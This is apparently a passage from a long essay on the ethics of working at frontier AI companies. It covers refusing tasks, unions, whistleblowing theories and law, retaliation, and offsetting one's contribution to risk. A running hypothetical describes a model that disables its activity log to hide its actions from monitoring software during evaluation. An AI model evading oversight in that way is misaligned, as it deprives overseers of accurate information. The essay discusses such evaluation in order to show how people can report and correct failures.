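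The companies have enough internal disagreement to produce refusals. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which retells an Axios story from late November, describes staff at both companies who fear that new internal models are too powerful to use safely. Some of them may already be turning down work. Neither an employee who refuses a task nor a manager who quietly reassigns it has a reason to announce it, so it's hard to tell whether refusals over safety are rare or just unreported.

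The best-documented refusal is by a company. Nolan reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to reject the Pentagon's terms, and that the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others signed, so the military still got AI models on the terms it wanted. A rival can take over work that a company refuses, just as a colleague can take over work that an engineer refuses.

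### What technical workers feel able to do

Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States for *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026). Respondents ranked six factors that mattered in a job, putting pay first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns last, at 5.01. Some had applied to a company connected with a practice that they said worried them, such as military work or invading privacy. After seeing examples of what the company had done, only 55% of this group said they were less likely to apply.

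Respondents gave familiar reasons for applying anyway. Some said that someone else would take the job, others that every large company does such things, and about a fifth said the salary and prestige mattered more. Many said it would depend on their role. One would have felt differently about a team that directly developed weapons. These people seem to expect to refuse particular tasks once they are hired. The sample was small and not representative, and the survey can't show whether any of them will.

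Once people are hired, they may find it harder to refuse a task than they expected. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers, who usually coordinate what a software team builds, and surveyed 303 more. The managers said they uphold standards set by more senior people, although other staff tend to see them as the ones who can stop a bad release. They could review their own team's work or protect users' data without permission, but they needed the organisation's support to delay a release. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed to them or the company had written principles. An engineer therefore has good reason to base a refusal on a written commitment where she can.

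Chiodo's notes offer advice rather than evidence. He warns that an employer can threaten to fire someone who objects, or offer her a bonus, a promotion or a more interesting project. He tells his students that almost everyone has a price and asks them to consider their own, from their current salary up to a trillion dollars. He also thinks they are harder to replace than employers suggest. Somebody else might do the work, but a replacement may take months to find and may struggle to understand the old team's code, and by then the opportunity for a harmful project may have passed.

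This is good advice for a specialist, but it will probably become less useful as AI makes many engineers easier to replace. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) reports that employees told him they want to unionise now, before companies can say that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

### Refusing together

Someone who refuses alone mostly risks her own position. But if the task passes to a colleague who is less able to refuse, such as a foreign worker whose visa depends on the job, she may also make things worse for him. She should find out who would get the work before she refuses, and tell that person why she turned it down.

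A group can solve this problem if all its members refuse the work. Chiodo recommends that teams agree beforehand on what they won't build, or that if one member objects to a task, the others will refuse it too. The second agreement gives every member a veto, which seems reasonable for five people and a short list of tasks, such as removing safeguards to meet a deadline. In a department of 500, it would let the most easily alarmed person stop almost anything, and it would bind colleagues who think the work is right.

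People also tend to find it easier to refuse when others refuse too. Chiodo teaches Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger what looked like electric shocks of up to 450 volts, although nothing would have happened to them if they had stopped. In a later version, two actors posing as volunteers refused partway through, and only 4 of 40 real volunteers continued to the end. Critics doubt that everyone believed the shocks were real, but that doesn't easily explain why so many fewer continued in the later version.

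People considering refusal may not know how many others in their field share their concerns. In Abdalla and colleagues' survey, 30% of respondents were concerned about their work serving military purposes, but only 17% thought this was the usual view in their field. On invasions of privacy, 22% were strongly concerned, but only 1% thought their field was. An engineer who assumes that her teammates don't object should therefore ask a few of them before deciding that refusal is hopeless.

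Acting together has risks of its own. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, interviewed 44 people who had organised workers, from software engineers to gig workers, at 28 US workplaces. Many had seen employers retaliate, and some thought that companies had targeted organisers in layoffs. After one round of layoffs, people feared they would be in the next. One union collapsed when the company offered everyone money to leave and most accepted. Several interviewees still wanted a say over what their companies built, and drew inspiration from the Maven protests. Because the study recruited organisers, its interviewees had probably met more retaliation than most tech workers would.

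DeepMind's London staff have gone furthest. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members there, 98% supported seeking recognition for two unions. They want Google to restore the weapons commitment, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee what the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) calls a "right of moral refusal". According to Nolan, they also plan research strikes, in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

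A right of refusal protects the individual's conscience, but Google could grant it and give the work to someone else. A research strike is meant to put pressure on the company, regardless of who objects to a given task. A contributor who wants to reduce the risk, and not only her own part in it, needs something closer to the strike.

The July 2026 open letter asked less of the people who signed it, since none of them had to promise to stop doing anything. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) notes that vice presidents at Meta and Google supported it. If even a tenth of the signatories had agreed not to start a training run before its safety tests were finished, that promise would have demanded much more of them, and their employers could hardly have ignored it.

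### Legal protection for people who refuse

Most American employees work "at will", so a company can fire them for refusing almost any lawful task. Many states, including California, make an exception for someone who refuses to break the law. A company's safety promises are not normally law, but SB 53, a California act of 2025, requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An engineer at one of these companies who refuses to violate its framework may therefore have a claim. She should talk to a lawyer before she refuses.

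Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and working conditions, even without a union. It does much less for people who refuse work because of what a product may do to strangers. Workplace safety law likewise mainly protects workers who refuse tasks that put them in immediate danger. Sum and colleagues' interviewees thought that legal protection did little even where it existed, because employers can give other reasons for a dismissal. Some organisers received back pay, but one said that the penalty was nothing compared with what the company earned in a year.

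British employees have somewhat more protection, because after a qualifying period an employer needs a fair reason to dismiss them, though refusing a reasonable instruction can be one. In 2009 an appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change could count as a protected philosophical belief, and an engineer might argue the same for her beliefs about AI. If she succeeded, she would be protected from discrimination for holding them but would not have a general right to turn down work. Parliament has not given AI staff a conscience clause like the one in the Abortion Act.

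DeepMind's staff are therefore trying to get the right by contract. The company refused in May to recognise the staff's unions voluntarily, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. The company says it has acted in good faith throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn expects a vote soon among about 1,200 employees.

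Management argues that staff could bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which projects they work on. It has a point, because when the committee imposes recognition, the law requires an employer to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays, though the two sides can agree to discuss more. To get a right of refusal, staff would have to win the ballot and then persuade Google to go beyond what the law requires. Their main advantage is that DeepMind worries about losing them.

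## Raising concerns inside the company and in public

An engineer who refuses a task may protect nobody if her colleagues never learn why she refused. Someone who notices a danger that others have missed can often reduce the risk far more by telling them than by refusing silently.

A junior evaluator at a frontier AI company tests whether a new model hides its actions from the software that monitors it. The model passed last week. When she repeats the test with longer tasks, the model switches off its activity log in 9 of 200 attempts. The company plans to release the model in ten days, and nobody else has seen the result.

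### Recording the evidence and telling a manager

Before she talks to anyone about a concern, a contributor should write down the model version, the settings, what she expected, what happened and where the logs are, because she could lose access to all of it without notice. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, said he was called into a meeting, told that the company no longer trusted him, and walked out by a security guard who took his badge (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

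The record should stay on the company's systems. Copying the logs to her own laptop would give the company a good reason to dismiss her, and logs that show how a model evades monitoring could be dangerous if someone misused them. A lawyer can tell her what she may keep at home. Since 2016, American trade-secret law has let people share a trade secret in confidence with a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law.

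The best reason to wait at this point is that she might be wrong. Suppose 5% of new models have this fault, and the test catches 90% of those but also fails 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 45 faulty ones and 95 sound ones would fail, so only about 32% of the models that failed would be faulty. If a model also failed a second, independent test of the same accuracy, the figure would rise to 81%. But a bug in her code could make a sound model fail every time, so she should ask a colleague to write the second test.

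She shouldn't wait for that second test before telling her manager, since a day is plenty of time to rule out a silly mistake. If the alarm is false, he loses an hour or two. He may also know the explanation at once, for example that somebody changed how logging works in that test environment.

She should ask him in writing for an answer by a set date, for example whether the company will hold the release until somebody has explained the nine failures, with a reply due by Friday. Otherwise he can keep saying "we're looking into it" until the model is out. If he tells her to delete the result, she should go straight to somebody else.

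### Safety channels, the board and regulators

A formal safety channel takes the concern to people who don't work for her manager. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to let certain employees report anonymously. The company must send the employee monthly updates and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). Those schedules are far too slow for a release in ten days, so she should put the release date in her first sentence and speak to someone in person. Anonymity wouldn't help her much, since only she ran the test.

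If her manager has promised an answer by Friday, she should normally give him until Friday. Going around him on Wednesday would suggest that she doesn't trust him, and she may need his help. If Friday passes without an answer, or he calls the failures noise and can't say why, she has waited long enough.

Directors can overrule the chief executive, so the board is the right place for a complaint about senior management or one that the safety team has dismissed. But few directors could judge nine odd test runs, and executives may resent an employee who writes to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company had earlier given him a warning for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

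A regulator can demand documents while keeping the contributor's name and any dangerous details out of the newspapers. Neither California nor the European Union requires her to raise the concern with the company first. In California she could write to the Attorney General, and the state's emergency services office is supposed to take reports of critical safety incidents from anyone. She has most reason to go to a regulator early if she thinks managers might destroy the logs. If the company has already agreed to delay the release while it investigates, she should probably let it finish, because officials would be slower than the people already working on the problem.

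Staff at METR would understand the result better than most officials, but she needs written permission before she sends them anything. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI has not linked the firings to METR.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that internal policies were still being developed during the investigation. They ask the company to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. That request is reasonable whatever the truth about the firings, because employees can't follow a rule that nobody has written down.

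### De George's conditions for going public

Suppose none of this works. The manager calls the failures noise, the safety channel closes the case, and the board doesn't reply. The company releases the model with a safety report that says the model passed the monitoring test and cites the evaluator's earlier results. She now has to decide whether to tell the public.

The business ethicist Richard De George developed his answer in the early 1980s, partly by thinking about the engineers of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. The Ethics Centre describes his list as the standard framework in business ethics, and engineering students meet it in courses such as TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*. He sets five conditions:

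1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior.
3. If her superior did nothing effective, she has exhausted the other routes inside the company, including the board if possible.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

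If the first three conditions hold, she may go public. If all five hold, she must.

Some writers on engineering ethics have been stricter. *Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes a textbook's claim that engineers are obliged to blow the whistle whenever they are permitted to, because the code of America's National Society of Professional Engineers puts public safety ahead of duty to an employer. But few AI engineers belong to that society, and the rule would require someone to ruin herself for a warning she knows will achieve nothing.

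De George's conditions need some adjustment for AI. Hardly anyone can say that a model *will* do serious harm, so the first condition has to cover a serious enough risk of it. The third could let a company prevent a timely warning by stalling, since the board might take longer to reply than the model takes to reach customers. It seems enough that an employee has given each person a fair chance to act before it is too late.

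The fourth condition is the hardest for her to meet, because the logs that would convince an impartial observer are on the company's systems and she mustn't take them. She could still tell a regulator exactly which files to ask for.

### Davis's complicity theory

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis argues that De George's approach doesn't fit whistleblowers because it treats them like passers-by who can prevent an accident. A passer-by has to help only when helping requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often lose their careers. Many expose deception or waste, not the physical harm De George had in mind. Whistleblowers also usually fail to prevent the harm, or speak up too late.

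Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle. The evening before the Challenger launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and other engineers argued that it was too cold to fly safely. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died the next morning. Boisjoly became a whistleblower when he testified to the official inquiry, when it was too late to save the crew.

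Davis therefore thinks that the duty must "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", in words that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes. On his theory, a person must reveal what she knows if:

- she knows it through her work for an organisation that she joined voluntarily;
- she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong;
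- she believes that her own work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent;
- both beliefs are justified and true.

On Davis's account, Boisjoly had to testify because his silence would have made his work part of a misleading story about the accident. Davis does not consider whether speaking will change anything.

Defenders of De George answer that Davis has misread both the theory and the cases. For instance, Boisjoly's testimony couldn't save the Challenger crew, but it could help protect the next crew. This reply seems right about Boisjoly, but it works less well for someone who has good reason to think that nobody will listen.

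De George's conditions don't require the evaluator to go public, because she has no documents and expects the company to deny her story and most journalists to drop it. On Davis's theory she must speak anyway, because the company is misleading people about a danger and her earlier results are in the report that misleads them. Resigning wouldn't free her of the duty, because the report would still contain her work.

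De George's theory can also require disclosure where Davis's does not. If someone mistakenly sends the failed test to a recruiter at the same company, she may have proof she can lawfully give to a regulator who is ready to act. If she has also tried the internal routes, De George would say that she must give it to the regulator. Davis's theory gives her no such duty, because she did not learn of the failure through her own work and recruiting has nothing to do with the report. Davis could still say that she has an ordinary duty to rescue people when it requires little sacrifice.

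Davis seems right that the evaluator should correct her part in the deception whether or not doing so helps. He is less convincing about how much she must sacrifice, since a public accusation could end her career and change nothing. She can probably end her part in the deception with less sacrifice by asking the company in writing to remove her results from the report and, if it refuses, telling the Attorney General why she asked.

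### Whether the duty depends on share or on knowledge

If we divide a company's part in the risk equally among its employees, the evaluator and a payroll clerk get the same share. But only the evaluator knows about the failed test, so only she can report it. Her duty to tell her manager would be just as strong if she had joined the company that morning and added nothing to the risk.

The chief scientist may have contributed a thousand times as much to the risk as an engineer, but he can't report a test result he has never seen. His duty is to make sure the testing process brings such results to him. An engineer who doesn't read test results to avoid having to act on them can't use her ignorance as an excuse either.

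Davis requires some contribution to the wrong, but he doesn't say that a larger one creates a stronger duty. Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola don't make the duty depend on contribution. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2019), they argue that people who hold roles in an organisation owe one another an account of how they use the powers of those roles. When somebody misuses a role, the other members have a duty to report it so that the organisation can correct itself. On this view, whistleblowing is an ordinary part of working there rather than an act of heroism, and the organisation has to provide safe ways of doing it.

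Ceva and Bocchiola's argument explains very well why the evaluator must report a hidden failure before the release. The company pays her to find faults, so she isn't doing her job if she keeps quiet about one. The argument fits Coxon's public warning much less well, because he objected to what the company does openly and on purpose, and a company can build something too dangerous without anyone misusing their role. We need other arguments to explain why an engineer should warn people about the whole enterprise.

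An evaluator may be less sure that she has to report a failure if ten colleagues have seen the same result, because each may assume that someone else has reported it. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students overheard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. An evaluator who isn't sure whether anyone has reported a failure should therefore report it, since a duplicate report wastes only a few minutes.

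The size of a person's contribution to the risk probably matters more when reporting requires a large sacrifice. It is harder to justify asking a junior evaluator to give up her career to expose a false safety report than asking the same of the executive who approved it.

### Agreements that buy silence

Most AI staff have signed confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal what they learn at work. Some have also had to consider non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company even when they reveal nothing.

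Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle very advanced AI responsibly. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and he kept the equity. Later that year he told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained more influence over what was appropriate to publish.

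Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Six of them did so anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked the companies:

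- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns openly while protecting trade secrets;
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most contentious, because the employee would judge whether the other routes had failed. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. A company can therefore protect its secrets by building such a process.

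A promise to protect chip designs or customers' data is fair, and an employee should keep it. A promise to hide a serious danger from the people it threatens carries much less weight, because the employer had no right to ask for it and those people never agreed to it. Non-disparagement agreements are harder to defend because they protect no secrets. They also mislead outsiders, who can't tell whether a former employee is quiet because she is content or because she signed one.

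The evaluator should read what she has signed before she has a concern to raise, and show any severance agreement to a lawyer before she accepts it. For most people $2 million would be a lot to lose, and someone with a family to support need not be ashamed of signing. But someone who expects to warn the public should know that signing may prevent her from doing so.

### What the law protects in December 2026

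| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, and colleagues in the same kind of job who can investigate or correct the problem |
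| EU AI Act, Article 87, in force since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public in some cases |
| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Employees and many other workers | Danger to anyone's health or safety, crimes and other breaches of the law | The employer or a regulator, and others under stricter conditions |
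| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Superiors, regulators and Congress |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also bars companies from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

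California's AI law plainly covers the evaluator. It probably doesn't cover the engineer who restarts training runs, or recruiters and accountants, because assessing risk isn't their job. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also finds gaps, but credits the law with protecting people who report internally and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights.

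The engineer can fall back on an older California law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to her superiors. SB 53 makes this protection more useful because it forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the engineer reports that the company's safety report hides a failed test relevant to such a risk, she would be reporting a suspected breach. Neither law protects someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

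The European rules go further. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive lets people report to the authorities without first raising the concern inside the company, and it protects those who go public if the authorities take no appropriate action, normally within three months. It also protects people who go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger or irreversible damage. But it covers only breaches of the law, and an engineer in San Francisco who reports to Brussels could hardly rely on it to save her job.

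British law can protect a worker who discloses a likely danger to somebody's health or safety, even without a legal breach. It also voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which matters for DeepMind's London staff.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December.

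The Institute for Law & AI thinks the most important feature of Grassley's bill is that it protects warnings about danger even if the company has broken no law. To show why this matters, Sayidali and colleagues note that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and told the government. New York is the only state they mention whose law protects more than reports of illegal conduct. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, wants Congress to pass the bill, preferably in a stronger form. It notes that the bill would stop companies from using compulsory arbitration to keep disputes with whistleblowers private.

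### Retaliation

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation.

SB 53 gives covered employees a little protection against being fired for reporting concerns. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But anyone with wide access to a company's systems has probably broken some rule, which the company could cite as its reason.

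The case of Jasmine Wang, another of the three researchers OpenAI fired, shows how easily that can happen. She says OpenAI told her she had read an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct by all three but hasn't said what they did.

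Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, left the company in July. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify so drastic a step, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). OpenAI may have good legal reasons to say little about former employees, but its silence discourages the people who remain, because they can't tell which conduct to avoid. An evaluator should therefore give up any access she no longer needs before raising a concern, and keep the confirmation that it was removed.

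The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) raises the question of whether whistleblowing can be a duty when employers so often demote, bully or fire the people who do it. This is a serious doubt about a duty to disclose publicly. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to tell a manager about a failed test, which most managers would welcome. If a company punishes even that, its staff have good reason to go to a regulator next time.

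### Leaks, false alarms and ignored warnings

Someone who publishes a way around a model's safeguards helps anyone who wants to use it, even if she meant to embarrass the company into fixing the flaw. The evaluator can say publicly that the model disabled its log, how often it did so, and that the company knew. She should share the prompts and settings that made it happen only with people who can repair the fault.

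Leaks can also hurt people who are working on the same problem. On 1 September *The Information* reported concerns that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, was harder to monitor. OpenAI staff suspected the three researchers of being the source. They deny it and say the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits on models that nobody can monitor. Before going to a journalist, an employee should try to find out whether a colleague is already negotiating a solution.

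A false alarm does much more harm in public than in a manager's office. It can hurt innocent colleagues, and people will take the next warning less seriously, whoever gives it. The evaluator should therefore have better evidence before she talks to a newspaper than before she talks to a regulator, who can check the claim in private. If she goes public and turns out to be wrong, she owes a correction as prominent as the accusation.

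Even a correct warning may have no effect. A written one may still be useful, because after an accident the company can't say that nobody knew, and investigators will know whom to ask.

General warnings are easier to ignore than specific ones. David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He also led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for and guards against severe dangers. He blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule. Few people were better placed to judge that culture, but readers have no way to inspect it. OpenAI replied, among other things, that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, which is just as hard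 to check.

Some commenters thought that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares he holds and how many he has sold. The request is fair and easy to meet, but any shares he still holds make his warning more believable, because he will lose money if people act on it.

Robinson has an unusual connection to the launches he worries about, because outsiders relied on his reports when deciding whether to trust the models. Davis's theory would give him a particularly strong duty to speak if he came to think the reports had made the company look more careful than it was. He could make his warning easier to check by giving figures, such as the number of days between the last safety test and each of the 12 launches. If those dates are confidential, he can say so and ask the company to publish them.

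## Offsetting a contribution through safety work or donations

An engineer who has warned everyone she can has still helped to build the models she warned about. She could try to offset her work by removing as much risk as it added. Philosophers developed most of the arguments about offsetting in debates over carbon emissions, because anyone who takes a flight can pay someone to plant trees.

### Broome's case for carbon offsets

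Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, estimates very roughly that someone born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide in her life, and that these emissions will shorten other people's lives by some months in total. She can offset her emissions for a few hundred dollars a year, at around ten dollars a tonne. But offsetting is a poor way to make the world better, because the same money given to a tuberculosis charity could extend somebody's life by years or decades.

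Broome thinks the emitter should offset anyway, as a matter of justice. A surgeon may not kill a hospital visitor and use her organs to save five patients, because the surgeon owes it to the visitor not to harm her. The emitter likewise owes it to the people her emissions endanger not to harm them, and curing someone else's tuberculosis does nothing for them. Offsetting prevents the harm, because a person who emits a tonne and causes somebody to remove a tonne has not warmed the planet. In his book *Climate Matters*, published the same year, Broome wrote: "If you successfully offset all your emissions, you do no harm by emissions."

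On this view, offsetting isn't a form of compensation, since it leaves nobody to compensate. It also requires less knowledge than compensation, because an emitter only has to know how many tonnes she emits, not how much harm they do. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022), however, rejects the implication that an average American may emit more than 14 tonnes a year without guilt if he pays $210.

Unlike carbon emissions, AI risk can't be counted in tonnes. The engineer can't measure how much her work adds to the risk or how much a safety project reduces it, so she has to make two very uncertain estimates and hope that they match. Broome admits it is hard to be sure that a carbon reduction happens after someone has paid for it, and with AI risk nobody may ever find out whether the reduction happened.

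### Whether offsetting harms some people to help others

John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, reply that the weather is too chaotic for Broome's argument to work. In their example, Nikita flies from London to Thailand and pays for enough trees to absorb the flight's emissions. Emissions over the Atlantic in May and new trees in the Congo Basin in June affect the weather differently, and the differences grow until, decades later, they change when and where storms and droughts strike. As a result, some people die who would otherwise have lived, while others are saved. They compare Nikita to Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety in poor countries, preventing at least as many deaths.

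Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, argue that pairing a risky act with one that reduces the risk sometimes makes both permissible. They defend this view in a later paper, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, with an example in which a draw from a bag will decide which of a hundred people suffers a harm. You shake the bag just before the draw. There is a 99% chance that you change who gets hurt, but everyone still has a 1 in 100 chance of being hurt, so you have imposed no risk on anybody.

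Barry and Cullity contrast this with Greg, whose motorboat releases a toxin into one river while he runs a toxin extractor in another. People on the first river are now more likely to be poisoned, and they can fairly object. Barry and Cullity think that someone who offsets emissions by removing enough carbon at the right time is like someone shaking the bag, because nobody can say in advance who will gain and who will lose.

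John and colleagues answer with the case of Carolina, a mercenary who fires into the air so that her bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians half a minute later. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which lowers each civilian's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. She has still acted very wrongly, but she was trying to kill people for money, which may explain most of our reaction. Barry and Cullity claim only that an offsetter is not reckless or negligent, and they allow that she may be acting wrongly in another way.

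The dispute matters much less if the harm is human extinction. The 82 expected deaths that the engineer adds in the worked example amount to raising everybody's chance of dying by one in a hundred million. If she also lowers that chance by the same amount, nobody's prospects are worse. Her actions may still change what happens, as shaking the bag does, but causing or preventing extinction would affect everyone alike, so she can't be helping some people at the expense of others.

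The engineer could be doing that with smaller disasters. Suppose she makes a model better at breaking into computers and offsets this by funding research on whether models deceive their users. The hospital patients who suffer when criminals use the model may get nothing from the research, so she is in Greg's position. *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (Elson 2024) argues that shifting harms need not be unjust, but the patients could reasonably ask why she didn't fund better security for hospitals.

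An offset that comes late can also leave people worse off. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024), a reply to Elson, suggests that the delay can increase the risk from emissions. Barry and Cullity think the delay hardly matters for carbon, much of which stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. They calculate that a lifetime of emitting shortens other people's lives by about six months in total without offsets, but by only about four hours if the offsets take effect a year after the emissions. But Hubinger's estimate of AI risk covers only ten years. An offset that starts a year late misses a tenth of that period, and one that starts after ten years misses all of it.

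### What counts as an offset

People use "offsetting" for three kinds of good deed. The engineer could cancel risk she added herself, for example by fixing a fault she introduced in the code that stops a training run when a safety test fails. She could lower the same risk by other means, such as paying outside evaluators to examine another company's model. Or she could do unrelated good, such as paying for malaria nets.

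For carbon, John and colleagues accept only the first kind of offset. They doubt that preventing a similar harm to a stranger is any closer to making amends than preventing a different harm, although it may show other people that the offsetter takes the harm seriously. For extinction, the first two kinds are nearly equivalent, because everyone gets the same protection whichever company's model the engineer makes safer.

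The engineer might do more good by buying malaria nets, even though they don't reduce the risk from AI. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* makes the general point that a chance to do much more good elsewhere can outweigh a person's reasons to remedy her own wrong. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) replies that offsetting can satisfy some of the duties we owe to particular people, which gives us stronger reasons to offset than to support more effective charities. The reply seems right about what the engineer owes to the people she has endangered, since protecting a child in Malawi doesn't make up for endangering a woman in Peru.

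Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* gives two further cases that limit what she can count as an offset. In the first, townspeople pay a man to take 100 units of toxin out of their river. He does so, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. He can't count the removal as an offset for his trip, because he already owed it to the townspeople. In the same way, if an AI company has promised the public that it will test a model, the engineer who runs the test can't count it as an offset for the rest of her work.

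In the second case, the man pays his neighbour Ned, who was about to pollute the river, to stay at home. The man then pollutes it himself by the same amount. Barry and Cullity give him no credit for paying Ned. Under their rule, someone would get credit for research that makes AI models safer, but not for donating to a campaign that makes a rival company slow down.

Berkey thinks the rule is too strict. In his example, the river already holds 1,000 units, and the man's trip and Ned's will each add 100. Extracting 100 units would cost $100, and Ned would stay at home for $50. If the man spends $100 on extraction, or only pays Ned to stay at home, the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned and spends the other $50 on extraction, it ends up with 1,050. Everyone downstream would prefer that, but Barry and Cullity's rule forbids it. Berkey would let the man combine the two, as long as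 he spends at least as much as it would cost to extract his own pollution.

Berkey's view suits AI better. The people at risk have no reason to care whether an engineer's money pays for research or a campaign, as long as it lowers the danger as much as it can. But he thinks nobody should pay less for an offset because other people are behaving badly. Carbon offsets cost little partly because so few people buy them, and he argues that emitters should pay what offsets would cost if everyone who owed one bought one. Few AI employees pay for offsets either, so on Berkey's view the engineer should spend far more than the cheapest good project requires.

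### Working out an offset

The engineer can work out what she needs to do in four steps:

1. Estimate the risk she has added, or will add.
2. Choose something that lowers the same risk.
3. Discount it for the chance that it fails.
4. Discount it again for whatever other people would have done without her.

The table compares two engineers at the company in the worked example. The first spends four days a week making models more capable and one day on safety. The second works only on capabilities and donates $500,000 worth of her shares. The calculations for both assume that half of safety projects achieve nothing, and that half of what each engineer does or pays for would have happened anyway. These proportions are guesses.

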